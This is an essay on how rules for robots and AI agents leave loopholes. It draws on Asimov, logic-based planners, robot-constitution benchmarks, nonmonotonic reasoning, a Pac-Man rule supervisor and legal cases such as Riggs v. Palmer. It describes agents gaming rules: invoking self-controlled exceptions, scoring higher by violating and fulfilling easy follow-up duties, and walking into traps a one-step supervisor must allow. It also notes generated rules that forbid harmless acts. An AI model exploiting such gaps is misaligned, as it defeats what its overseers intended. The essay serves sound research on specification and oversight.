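
Robots that follow the Zeroth Law may break the wording of the First Law to serve what they take to be its purpose. This is the reverse of exploiting a loophole, but it may be no safer, because the robots decide what the purpose is.

### Who uses the gap

Clarke discusses two more cases that belong in the comparison. In "Risk" (1955), a human tells a robot to pull a control bar "firmly", and the robot, which is much stronger than a person, bends it. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot gives people the answers they want to hear, because it counts disappointment as harm.

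| Story | What happens | Kind of failure | Who uses a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Runaround" | Speedy circles the selenium pool | conflict between laws | nobody |
| "Risk" | a robot bends the control bar | ignorance of what the order meant | nobody |
| "Liar!" | a robot tells people comforting lies | redefinition of "harm" | nobody |
| *The Naked Sun* | two robots poison a drink between them | human manipulation | the poisoner |
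| *Robots and Empire* | robots attack people with the wrong accent | redefinition of "human being" | the robots' makers |
| *Robots and Empire*, "The Evitable Conflict" | humanity comes before individuals | redefinition of whom the law protects | robots, to serve its purpose as they see it |
| "Little Lost Robot" | Nestor 10 hides | deliberate use of a gap | the robot |
| "Little Lost Robot" | a robot drops a weight on a man | deliberate use of a gap | a robot, in Calvin's warning |

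Only the last two rows show a robot deliberately using a gap to defeat an instruction's purpose. One is hypothetical, and in the other the robot exploits a scientist's angry remark, which is an order under the Second Law but not itself a law. The table covers well-known stories, and a survey of all Asimov's fiction might find more such cases. But Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, also find breakdowns more than cunning. They read the stories as tests of how brittle human-robot interaction is, and one theme they list is that correct, timely action can't be guaranteed in every situation.

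A rough count across the genre shows a similar pattern. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall 13,058 moments from 783 works and label the reasons for an AI's or robot's bad decisions. The most common labels were misinterpreting directives (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Exploiting a loophole was not among the top ten, although "misinterpreting directives" may include some loopholes. Some plot details may be wrong because they came from the model's memory.

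One story is enough to prove that a gap exists. If the shortened law is applied act by act, Calvin's falling weight would get around it, even if no robot ever thought of the trick. But we can't learn from stories how often an agent would find such a gap, because the author finds it first and builds a plot around it, and a robot that did its job properly would not supply a plot. Clarke quotes Asimov's relief that he could always find a new angle in the laws' 61 words.

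### A planner that avoids harm

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn "do not harm" into something a program could check. In one of their examples, a software robot is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

Their agent is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. The starting state is *W*₀, the state after the first action is *W*₁, and so on up to the final state *W*ₙ. They add two kinds of rule.

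- **dont-disturb(*C*)** requires that if condition *C* holds in *W*₀, it also holds after every action.
- **restore(*C*)** requires only that if *C* holds in *W*₀, it holds again in *W*ₙ, unless the goal itself makes that impossible.

If *C* contains a variable, such as "file *f*", the requirement applies separately to every file. The planner ranks dont-disturb above the user's goal, and that goal above restore. It therefore refuses an order that it can carry out only by deleting valuable files, but will leave a compressed file uncompressed if it cannot carry out the order otherwise.

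Weld and Etzioni protect the documents with the condition "*f* is on backup tape or *f* is a file". Before the planner adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion could make this condition false. If so, it has up to four options. It can ignore the threat if the effect already held at the start, avoid the circumstances in which the action has that effect, make another part of the condition true, or drop the action and look for another. Here only the last two are possible, so the planner either copies the document to tape before deleting it or finds another way to free space. The check is quick, and its running time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraints.

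Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to a utility function, which scores every outcome, partly because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan. Their planner accepts any plan that achieves the goal and satisfies the constraints, which removes one reason to search for loopholes.

Loopholes can remain, however. Suppose the software robot can also empty a file, removing its contents but keeping its name. That frees the disk space, and the condition still holds because *f* is still a file, but the document is gone. A planner that has rejected deletion will look for another action, and might well try emptying the file next. The designer could protect the contents too, but would then have to think of whatever else the condition leaves out.

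Unlike Asimov's robots, the planner also knows the starting state completely and correctly, can predict every effect of its actions, and operates in a world where nothing changes unless it acts. These assumptions exclude the poisoning in *The Naked Sun*, which depends on the robots' ignorance. The inaction clause also has little effect, since nobody else can cause harm.

Weld and Etzioni suggest extending the rules to other people by naming whom each rule restrains, so that an agent could stop Sam from deleting his own files. They expect users would find this extremely annoying. The agent would not know what Sam was trying to do, and might tidy up while he was still working. If it lacked complete information, it might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

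### Robot constitutions

A language model can apply rules written in English, so a designer no longer has to translate "harm" into logic. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested the Three Laws alongside hundreds of other "constitutions", its term for lists of rules placed at the start of a model's prompt. People wrote some of them, and a language model generated others by describing possible dangerous situations, writing rules to prevent them and merging the rules.

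The team's ASIMOV Benchmark uses pictures of everyday scenes, injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. An image model has edited many of the pictures to add a hazard, such as a small child beside a robot. In each case, the model being tested reads an instruction and judges whether carrying it out would violate the constitution. The score is the share of its answers that agree with people's judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable.

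In a second version of the test, the prompt instructs the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly following its constitution. Any remaining agreement with people should come mainly from the rules. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random answers would score about 50%.

| Rules in the prompt | Characters | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
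| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal test, a model given the Three Laws scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than one given no rules. Even that comparison favours the Laws, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. A model given only the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, so most of the agreement probably comes from what the model already understands. When values are reversed, long and specific constitutions do best. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can follow a specific rule, such as one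 against leaving a fenced area, without any idea of good or bad.

The amendments in the table come from automated patching, in which a language model repeatedly invents a situation where a rule gives a bad result and rewrites the rule to cover it. In one such situation for the First Law, a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient counts as injury. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

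Amendments improved several of the generated constitutions, in one case raising the average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but they made the Three Laws worse on this benchmark. On the science fiction questions in *SciFi-Benchmark*, one amendment to the Three Laws raised the normal score from 91.0% to 95.8% but cut the score with values reversed from 70.9% to 45.0%. This is probably because "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgement than "do not injure", and the reversed-values test corrupts that judgement.

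The same process uncovered a real loophole. One generated rule, inspired by Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot to start violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. The model found that a robot could use the exception to justify harming people, and rewrote the rule to forbid self-defence that put any human at risk. The researchers had instructed the model to look for problems. A robot doing another task might never check its rules for loopholes, or might find the exception and not correct it.

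Rules can also forbid too much. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because it classified the fruit as a fragile item. Another generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision.

None of these scores measures how readily a robot would exploit a loophole. The model judges instructions that someone else wrote, so it has no goal to pursue and no plans to choose between.

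*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which gives the model a slightly more involved task. It states a physical limit, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and asks the model to point to suitable objects in a picture. Across 164 pairs of pictures and limits, the tested models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. These are open violations, since the chosen objects break the stated limit. The models did worst on limits involving the shape and type of the robot's gripper, which suggests that they often failed to recognize that a rule applied.

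Google DeepMind's newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing an agent. It tests whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A robot could do well on all three and still lay a mat over the puddle if the mat looked safe.

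## Rules whose exceptions cannot all be listed

Sermanet and colleagues' method for patching robot constitutions does not show a designer when to stop patching. The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into the same problem in the 1970s with simpler rules that only describe what an action normally achieves.

### Boats and potatoes

Nobody can list every condition under which a rule fails or an action doesn't have its usual effect. McCarthy called this the **qualification problem**. A robot might know that people can cross a river by boat, but *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) points out that this may not work if the boat leaks or has no oars. A designer can add those two conditions, but a critic can then ask about a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk.

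A longer list also makes the rule harder to use. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy notes that a rowing boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A robot that had to check every such requirement would hardly ever set off, and somebody could still think of another requirement.

The usual example today is a potato in a car's tail pipe, which *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) credits secondhand to McCarthy. The potato stops the engine from starting, but no sensible driver checks for one before turning the key. Checking would not rule one out anyway, since someone could put a potato in while the driver walked round to the door.

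### The solver who wanted a bridge

McCarthy's 1980 paper illustrates the problem with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries there. A program can record each stage as three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and moves to 220 if one missionary and one cannibal row across. The expected solution reaches 000 in 11 crossings.

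McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who, after some thought, suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If the poser excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. When the poser gives up and tells him the answer, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Once the poser has excluded that, the solver suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

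The bridge is a loophole. Using it meets every stated condition, since everyone gets across and nobody is eaten, but the puzzle was supposed to make the solver work out a rowing schedule. Adding "there is no bridge" would leave other loopholes open, just as banning mats in the office kitchen left the robot free to use paper. The puzzle doesn't rule out the leak or the sea monster either, and these make the intended solution fail. McCarthy points out that the sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak" contradicts nothing in the puzzle.

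The person posing the puzzle could add that there is no other way to cross and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy calls this cheating, because people solve the puzzle without being told these things. He suspects that the only wording without loopholes would amount to giving the solver the three-digit representation in English. He also rejects the suggestion that a program should treat bridges as improbable. People settle on the ordinary reading before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

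Suggesting a bridge defeats the purpose of a river-crossing puzzle, but the same suggestion, even in the same words, would help six real travellers. Similarly, McCarthy says that puzzle solvers may take it as a rule that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common knowledge imply, while people at an actual river should treat this as a reasonable guess and be ready to drop it.

### Three ways to write "unless something is wrong"

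Classical logic does not allow this kind of guess, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A robot that has concluded that it can use the boat must be able to withdraw that conclusion when it learns about the leak.

Logicians have developed several kinds of nonmonotonic reasoning that allow this. To compare three of them, suppose the office manager now orders the robot to mop up any liquid on the floor unless it is an exception, and names the water in the dog's bowl as one.

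**Circumscription**, McCarthy's own proposal, lets a program assume that the only exceptions are those that its facts force it to accept. Let *A*(*P*) be the stated facts about a condition *P*, and let Φ be any condition that one might put in its place. The program may then assume that

( *A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) ⊃ *P*(*x*)) ) ⊃ ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) ⊃ Φ(*x*)),

where ∧ means "and", ⊃ means "implies" and ∀*x* means "for every *x*". In words, if Φ fits all the stated facts about *P*, and everything that satisfies Φ also satisfies *P*, then nothing else satisfies *P*.

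In the kitchen example, *P* means "is an exception", and the only stated fact about *P* is that the bowl is an exception. Let Φ(*x*) be "*x* is the bowl". Φ fits this fact, and anything that satisfies Φ is an exception, so the formula implies that the bowl is the only exception. The puddle is not the bowl, so the robot must mop it up. If the manager later exempts a bucket too, Φ no longer fits the facts, and the robot concludes that the bowl and the bucket are the only exceptions.

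McCarthy also describes the result in terms of models, which are complete descriptions of possible situations in which all the stated sentences are true. A model is minimal if removing any of its exceptions would make one of those sentences false. Any conclusion a program reaches by circumscription is true in every minimal model.

**Default rules**, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, have the form

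α : M β / γ,

which means "if you believe α, and it is consistent to believe β, then believe γ". The manager's order becomes

liquid(*x*) : M mop(*x*) / mop(*x*).

The robot knows that the puddle is liquid, and none of its facts contradict mopping up the puddle, so it concludes that it should do so. If its facts include "do not mop up the bowl", the default doesn't apply to the bowl. McCarthy considers defaults less general than circumscription. For example, a program with a default that any given block is not on block A can conclude this about each block in turn, but it needs a separate default to conclude that there are no blocks on A.

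Defaults can also conflict. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not, there are two coherent sets of beliefs about Nixon, which Reiter calls extensions. Reiter held that a reasoner selects one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. The risk is that an agent with something to gain could select the extension that suits it.

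**Defeasible logic** settles such conflicts with an explicit priority relation, written >. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it, and a defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establish one. The manager's order becomes

*r*₁: liquid ⇒ mop  
*r*₂: dog's bowl ⇒ not mop  
*r*₂ > *r*₁.

To prove a conclusion, the program finds a rule that supports it and checks that every rule against it either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. For the bowl, both rules apply and *r*₂ overrides the other, so the program concludes that the robot should not mop. Without the third line, neither rule would override the other, so the program could not prove either conclusion.

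With all three methods, the designer doesn't have to list exceptions that nobody expects to arise, but none of the methods supplies an exception that the designer forgot. Judges may create a new exception when a case calls for it, but this robot would empty a paddling pool if the designer had forgotten to make an exception for it.

They also give little protection against the mat loophole. Circumscription closes the bridge loophole by assuming that there is no bridge, and McCarthy says that this conclusion no longer follows once the facts include one. An agent in a real kitchen can see the mat, so it can't assume that there isn't one. Even within the puzzle, hanging on to the outside of the boat is hard to exclude, because it requires no object that the text leaves out. Someone would have to state the common knowledge about boats in a way that rules it out.

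### The gun that unloads itself

Researchers hoped the same methods would solve the **frame problem**, which is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that someone paints and then moves. In classical logic, one cannot conclude that the object keeps its new colour without a further sentence stating that moving things does not recolour them. With *M* actions and *N* properties, a designer may need almost *M* × *N* such sentences. The obvious remedy is a single default rule that facts persist unless something abnormal happens.

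Hanks and McDermott used four axioms to test this remedy on a very short story, in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person. The story became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. A revised version of their paper appeared in 1987 as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*.

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
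3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot counts as abnormal with respect to staying alive.
4. Any fact that is true before an event is true afterwards, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

In Hanks and McDermott's notation, AB(*f*, *e*, *s*) means that event *e* in situation *s* is abnormal with respect to fact *f*. Circumscribing AB should minimize abnormalities and so predict a death, but they found two minimal models.

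| Stage | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends a life | waiting unloads the gun |

Every model contains at least one abnormality. In the intended model, everything persists until the shot, so the gun is still loaded and the shot is abnormal because it kills the person. In the unintended model, the shot is normal and the person survives, so the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. Each model has exactly one abnormality, which cannot be removed. Circumscription therefore yields only what the two models agree on, and after the shot they agree only that the person is either alive or dead.

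Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes with Reiter's defaults and with a third logic that McDermott had helped to design. This is a clear case of misformalisation, because they wrote the axioms in the most natural way and still did not capture what they intended. As with mopping and the mat, nothing in the axioms favours either the intended or the unintended model.

No agent in the story exploits a loophole, but an agent that relied on such axioms could. A robot forbidden to do anything it can prove to be lethal could fire, because it cannot prove from these axioms that the shot kills. A robot that must prove an action safe before taking it would not fire, because it cannot prove that the shot is safe either. If a robot may instead select one extension, as in Reiter's view, it can believe that the gun has become unloaded and fire without breaking its rule.

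### Replies to the shooting problem

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded during the wait, which comes before the shot, and the only abnormality occurs when it is fired. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a designer can specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities, such as earliest first.

Hanks and McDermott accepted that both proposals give the right answer here but doubted that this justified the logic. The answer comes from the preference for late abnormalities, and a person has to know which conclusions are right before choosing that preference. Other problems would need other preferences. They noted that even this one suits only the simple story, because if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

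Thielscher found the same trouble in the qualification problem. If someone tries to put a potato in a car's tail pipe and then tries to start the car, the natural prediction is that the potato goes in and the engine won't start. But in a second minimal model, the potato is too heavy to lift, so the pipe stays clear and the engine starts. Each model again has one abnormality. Thielscher argues that Shoham's preference handles this case but cannot deal with events whose outcome is uncertain, such as parking in a street with a known "tail pipe marauder" who may or may not strike. His own solution treats "something prevents this action" as an ordinary fact that is false at first by default and becomes true later only if something causes it. Putting the potato in the pipe causes the clog, but nothing causes the potato to be too heavy to lift, so the solution rules out the unintended model.

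In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Murray Shanahan avoids the problem by dividing the description into parts, including one for what actions do and one for which events happen, and circumscribing each separately. A program can then no longer assume an unexpected effect of waiting to avoid an expected effect of shooting, so it correctly predicts the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved" by methods of this kind.

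The wider problem of how to tell what is relevant remains. The Encyclopedia describes a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. Which effects matter depends on the robot's task, such as being able to fill the cup if it is making tea, or the shelf underneath being clear if it is cleaning. The choice of vocabulary is another difficulty. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on or off changes a fact about every particle. McCarthy had already noted that the results of circumscription depend on which predicates a designer uses. "As few exceptions as possible" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides what to count.

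### Switching a rule off

The exceptions so far have arisen by accident, but an agent can also cause one. Suppose the manager allows liquid to stay on the floor while a "cleaning in progress" sign is up. The robot puts up the sign, leaves the puddle and goes back to its charger. In a defeasible logic, the exception correctly overrides the rule, so the robot has no duty to mop. The mistake was to write an exception whose condition the robot controls. This closely resembles vacuous satisfaction, in which a controller satisfies an "if A then B" rule by preventing A.

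Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a traffic rule to show how exceptions work. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. In the notation for duties, where the subscript *O* stands for obligation, this becomes

red light ⇒*ₒ* not proceed  
safe right turn ⇝*ₒ* proceed.

A program also needs to be told that turning right counts as proceeding, and it needs a definition of safety, such as that moving within 1 m of another object is unsafe. A driver who wants to go straight on could get past the red light without breaking the rules by turning right, making a U-turn where that is legal and turning right again. The definition of safety has a gap too, since it would allow a car to pass a cyclist at speed with 1.1 m to spare.

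Making an exception apply is often proper. Weld and Etzioni meant their software robot to back up a document before deleting it, because the copy removes the reason for forbidding the deletion. But the cleaning sign was supposed to indicate that someone was cleaning, and the robot put it up when no one was.

### Chisholm's puzzle

Some rules apply only after an agent has broken another rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such rules are hard to write down. In the usual version of his example, four statements are true of a man called Jones.

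1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. If *g* stands for "he goes", *t* for "he tells them", ¬ for "not" and *O* for "it ought to be that", a natural translation is *O*(*g*), *O*(*g* ⊃ *t*), ¬*g* ⊃ *O*(¬*t*) and ¬*g*. In standard deontic logic, the traditional logic of duties, the first two imply *O*(*t*) and the last two imply *O*(¬*t*). Jones then ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which is a contradiction in this logic.

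Rewriting the second or third statement removes the contradiction, but the rewritten statement then follows from one of the other three and adds nothing to them. If the second becomes *g* ⊃ *O*(*t*), it follows from the fact that he does not go, because *g* is then false. If the third becomes *O*(¬*g* ⊃ ¬*t*), it follows from his duty to go.

The third statement creates a duty that arises because Jones has violated the original one, and fulfilling it does not undo the violation. An exception would cancel the original duty, so Jones would have done nothing wrong. Suppose the manager tells the robot to mop up spills and, if it has failed to mop, to put up a warning sign. A robot that puts up the sign and leaves the water has violated the first order. If a programmer encodes the second order as an exception with priority over the first, the same behaviour becomes compliant, and the robot can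 choose the sign as an easier alternative to mopping.

Counting how many rules are kept and broken can have the same effect. Suppose a robot maximises the number of rules it keeps minus the number it breaks, and that failing to mop up a puddle creates three easy duties: put up a sign, make a note in the log and email the manager. Mopping keeps one rule and breaks none, for a total of 1. Leaving the puddle and carrying out the three duties breaks one rule and keeps three, for a total of 2, so the robot scores higher by not mopping.

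### A supervisor for Pac-Man

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) uses defeasible logic to supervise a learning agent that plays Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet, loses 1 point for each time step, and gains or loses 500 points at the end. After it eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared", and it earns 200 points for each scared ghost it eats. The "vegan" version of the game forbids eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" version forbids eating only the blue one.

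The supervisor works on an agent that has already finished training. At each step, it turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and passes them to a theorem prover together with the rules. The main rule is simply

⇒*ₒ* ¬eat(pacman, ghost).

Further rules connect this with Pac-Man's actions. Moving north, for instance, counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and is in the cell to the north or in one next to that cell. This is deliberately cautious, since the ghost might move away. The supervisor removes every action that it can prove to be forbidden, and the agent chooses the remaining action it values most. If no action is compliant, the supervisor scores each action by the number of rules applied minus the number defeated and allows the one with the highest score, which Neufeld and colleagues call the lesser evil. The same subtraction went wrong in the kitchen, but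 here it cannot make the agent pass over a compliant action, because the supervisor uses it only when none exists.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games in each condition. The "hungry" agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts, and the "safe" one had learned to avoid all ghosts.

| Agent and rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
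| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian, danger areas added | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor stopped the hungry agent from eating ghosts without making it lose more games. The agent's score fell mostly because forbidding it to eat ghosts lowers the maximum from 2,170 points to 1,370.

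The few violations came from situations that the rule did not handle. Two ghosts can trap Pac-Man between them, or one can corner it, so that every move might count as eating a ghost. In another case, Pac-Man reaches a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The supervisor checks before the ghost is scared, so the prohibition does not apply, but the move then makes the ghost edible. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that the act is unethical.

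An agent trying to eat ghosts could exploit both gaps. Because the supervisor looks only one move ahead, the agent could deliberately walk into a trap where the supervisor must permit a lesser evil. It could also wait beside a power pellet until a ghost came near. The tested agent trained without the supervisor, so it couldn't have learned either trick. Its near-perfect record therefore shows that the supervisor works on a policy that hasn't learned to get around it.

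Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor's log to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a rule against entering these places when a ghost was near, and the violations disappeared. There had been only about one violation in 100 games, so the improvement could be chance. Unlike the exceptions for McCarthy's boat, these could all be listed because the maze is small and never changes.

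Later work has moved the rules into training. In Neufeld's 2022 paper, the theorem prover checks each action as the agent learns, and the agent is punished for any action the prover can prove is forbidden. The agent learned to behave like vegan Pac-Man under a more complicated rule about "benevolence", and the size of the punishment made no difference. But this approach turns the rule back into a score. If the prover misses a way of eating ghosts, the agent collects the 200 points without punishment and has a reason to do it again.

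*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with a different reasoning program and tested it on 1,000 games. It added a rule against Pac-Man standing still where a ghost could walk into him and get eaten, but by the paper's own account, Pac-Man may still eat a ghost. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) acknowledges that the training methods could handle only some systems of rules and, to cover more of them, adds a technique that counts violations.

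*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) addresses duties like Jones's. Its agents minimise penalties for breaking rules and earn nothing for keeping them. In case studies, the method handled exceptions, duties with time limits and duties that arise from a violation. It would also correct the cleaning robot's scoring. The robot would receive no penalty for mopping and one penalty for leaving the puddle, however many signs, log entries and emails followed.

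## How law treats compliance that defeats a rule's purpose

Neufeld's supervisor applies each rule exactly as its programmer wrote it. Judges also apply rules that other people wrote, but they can consider what a rule is for, and they judge conduct only after it has happened. Lawyers have long disagreed about how far a judge may let a rule's purpose override its wording.

### Vehicles in the park

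The best-known example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can show that the rule bans a toy car if it is a vehicle, but it can't determine whether it is one. Somebody has to decide that, and Hart thought a sensible decision would take social aims into account.

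In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of language **open texture**. Even a general term that seems clear may meet an unforeseen case that it neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. This is partly because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully settled what they want. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. McCarthy's robot lacked only facts about the boat, whereas Hart's legislator also lacks a complete aim. Hart added that legislators could settle everything in advance only if the world had a limited number of features and they knew all the ways these could combine. Pac-Man's maze comes close to meeting those conditions, unlike a public park.

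In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a rule's words alone do not settle even the easy cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in a park as a memorial. It is hard to tell whether a rule against vehicles in the park forbids this without asking what the rule is for. Fuller argued that an ordinary car seems an easy case only because any likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety, would exclude it.

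Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the letter of the law, but the man with the blanket is doing what it was meant to prevent. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man and freed the passenger would be unfaithful to the law.

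Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the station a better example than the truck. A truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, in which case the rule's wording and its purpose don't conflict. The passenger snoring in the station is certainly asleep, so the wording of that rule clearly covers him. Schauer also argues that the truck is a striking example only because "truck" and "vehicle" have meanings that don't depend on the rule's purpose, whereas nobody would think the rule banned a memorial bed of poppies.

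This disagreement affects whether loopholes can exist. If a rule's meaning always included its purpose, nobody could satisfy the rule and defeat the purpose, so a loophole requires wording that has a meaning of its own. A loophole can arise even when the wording clearly applies. Putting the mat over the puddle exploits the core of the word "visible", not its penumbra.

### Why people keep rules that misfire

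Schauer's earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), explains why following a rule can fail to serve its purpose. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy customers. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy people. Almost any rule that names a class of things instead of stating its justification will have both faults. The restaurant could avoid them by banning "anything annoying", but then somebody would have to judge each case individually.

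As DeCew explains in a review of the book, Schauer doesn't consider over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules defective. When a counterexample appears, people have to choose whether to keep the rule or revise it. They often apply a rule even though the result conflicts with its justification, and Schauer calls such a rule entrenched.

One reason to entrench a rule is that people who judge each case by the rule's purpose also make mistakes. Suppose the park rule gives the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases, while keepers using their own judgement would get 80 wrong. Following the rule then leads to 30 fewer mistakes, even though everyone can point to the 50 bad results.

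This calculation assumes that nobody exploits the rule's faults. Suppose 100 more visitors bring portable loudspeakers because they noticed that the rule doesn't mention them. The rule's errors rise to 150 in 1,100 cases, while the keepers, at their usual error rate, would make 88. The same wording now produces more errors than the keepers' judgement would, because people have started to look for its gaps.

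### The murderer who claimed under a will

In 1880, Francis Palmer, a New York farmer, made a will that left small gifts to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Two years later, Elmer, who was 16 and knew what the will contained, poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing it. A jury convicted Elmer of murder, and the daughters sued to keep him from inheriting.

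New York's statutes set out how to make a will and listed the ways to revoke or alter one. Palmer had made his will properly and had never revoked it in any of those ways. No provision barred a murderer from inheriting, so on a literal reading Elmer should inherit. The New York Supreme Court, a lower court, accepted this reading in *Preston v. Palmer*, remarking that the case might prompt legislators to disqualify murderers but that judges couldn't do it for them.

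New York's highest court reversed that decision by five votes to two in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Judge Robert Earl conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. But he argued that judges should imagine asking the lawmakers whether they had meant to include such a case, and answer as a reasonable lawmaker would. For example, he cited an old Bologna statute that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. Judges held that it did not apply to a barber who had opened a vein in the street.

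Earl also relied on a general principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong, which in his view limits every statute and contract. This argument doesn't depend on guessing what New York's legislators intended. The same principle also prevented Elmer from claiming the property as his grandfather's heir if the will failed.

Judge Gray dissented, although he said that the majority's view appealed to his conscience. He argued that the legislature had specified exactly how to revoke a will and had left the courts no power to add another way. He cited an 1854 case in which a man of 89 wanted to increase his daughter's share. His son, who stood to lose by the change, had the will and refused to hand it over, but the court still upheld it.

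Gray objected that the majority was in effect writing a new will for Palmer, perhaps in favour of people he would not have chosen. He also thought it was adding to the punishment the criminal law had set. Earl replied that the decision took nothing from Elmer and merely stopped him from acquiring property by crime.

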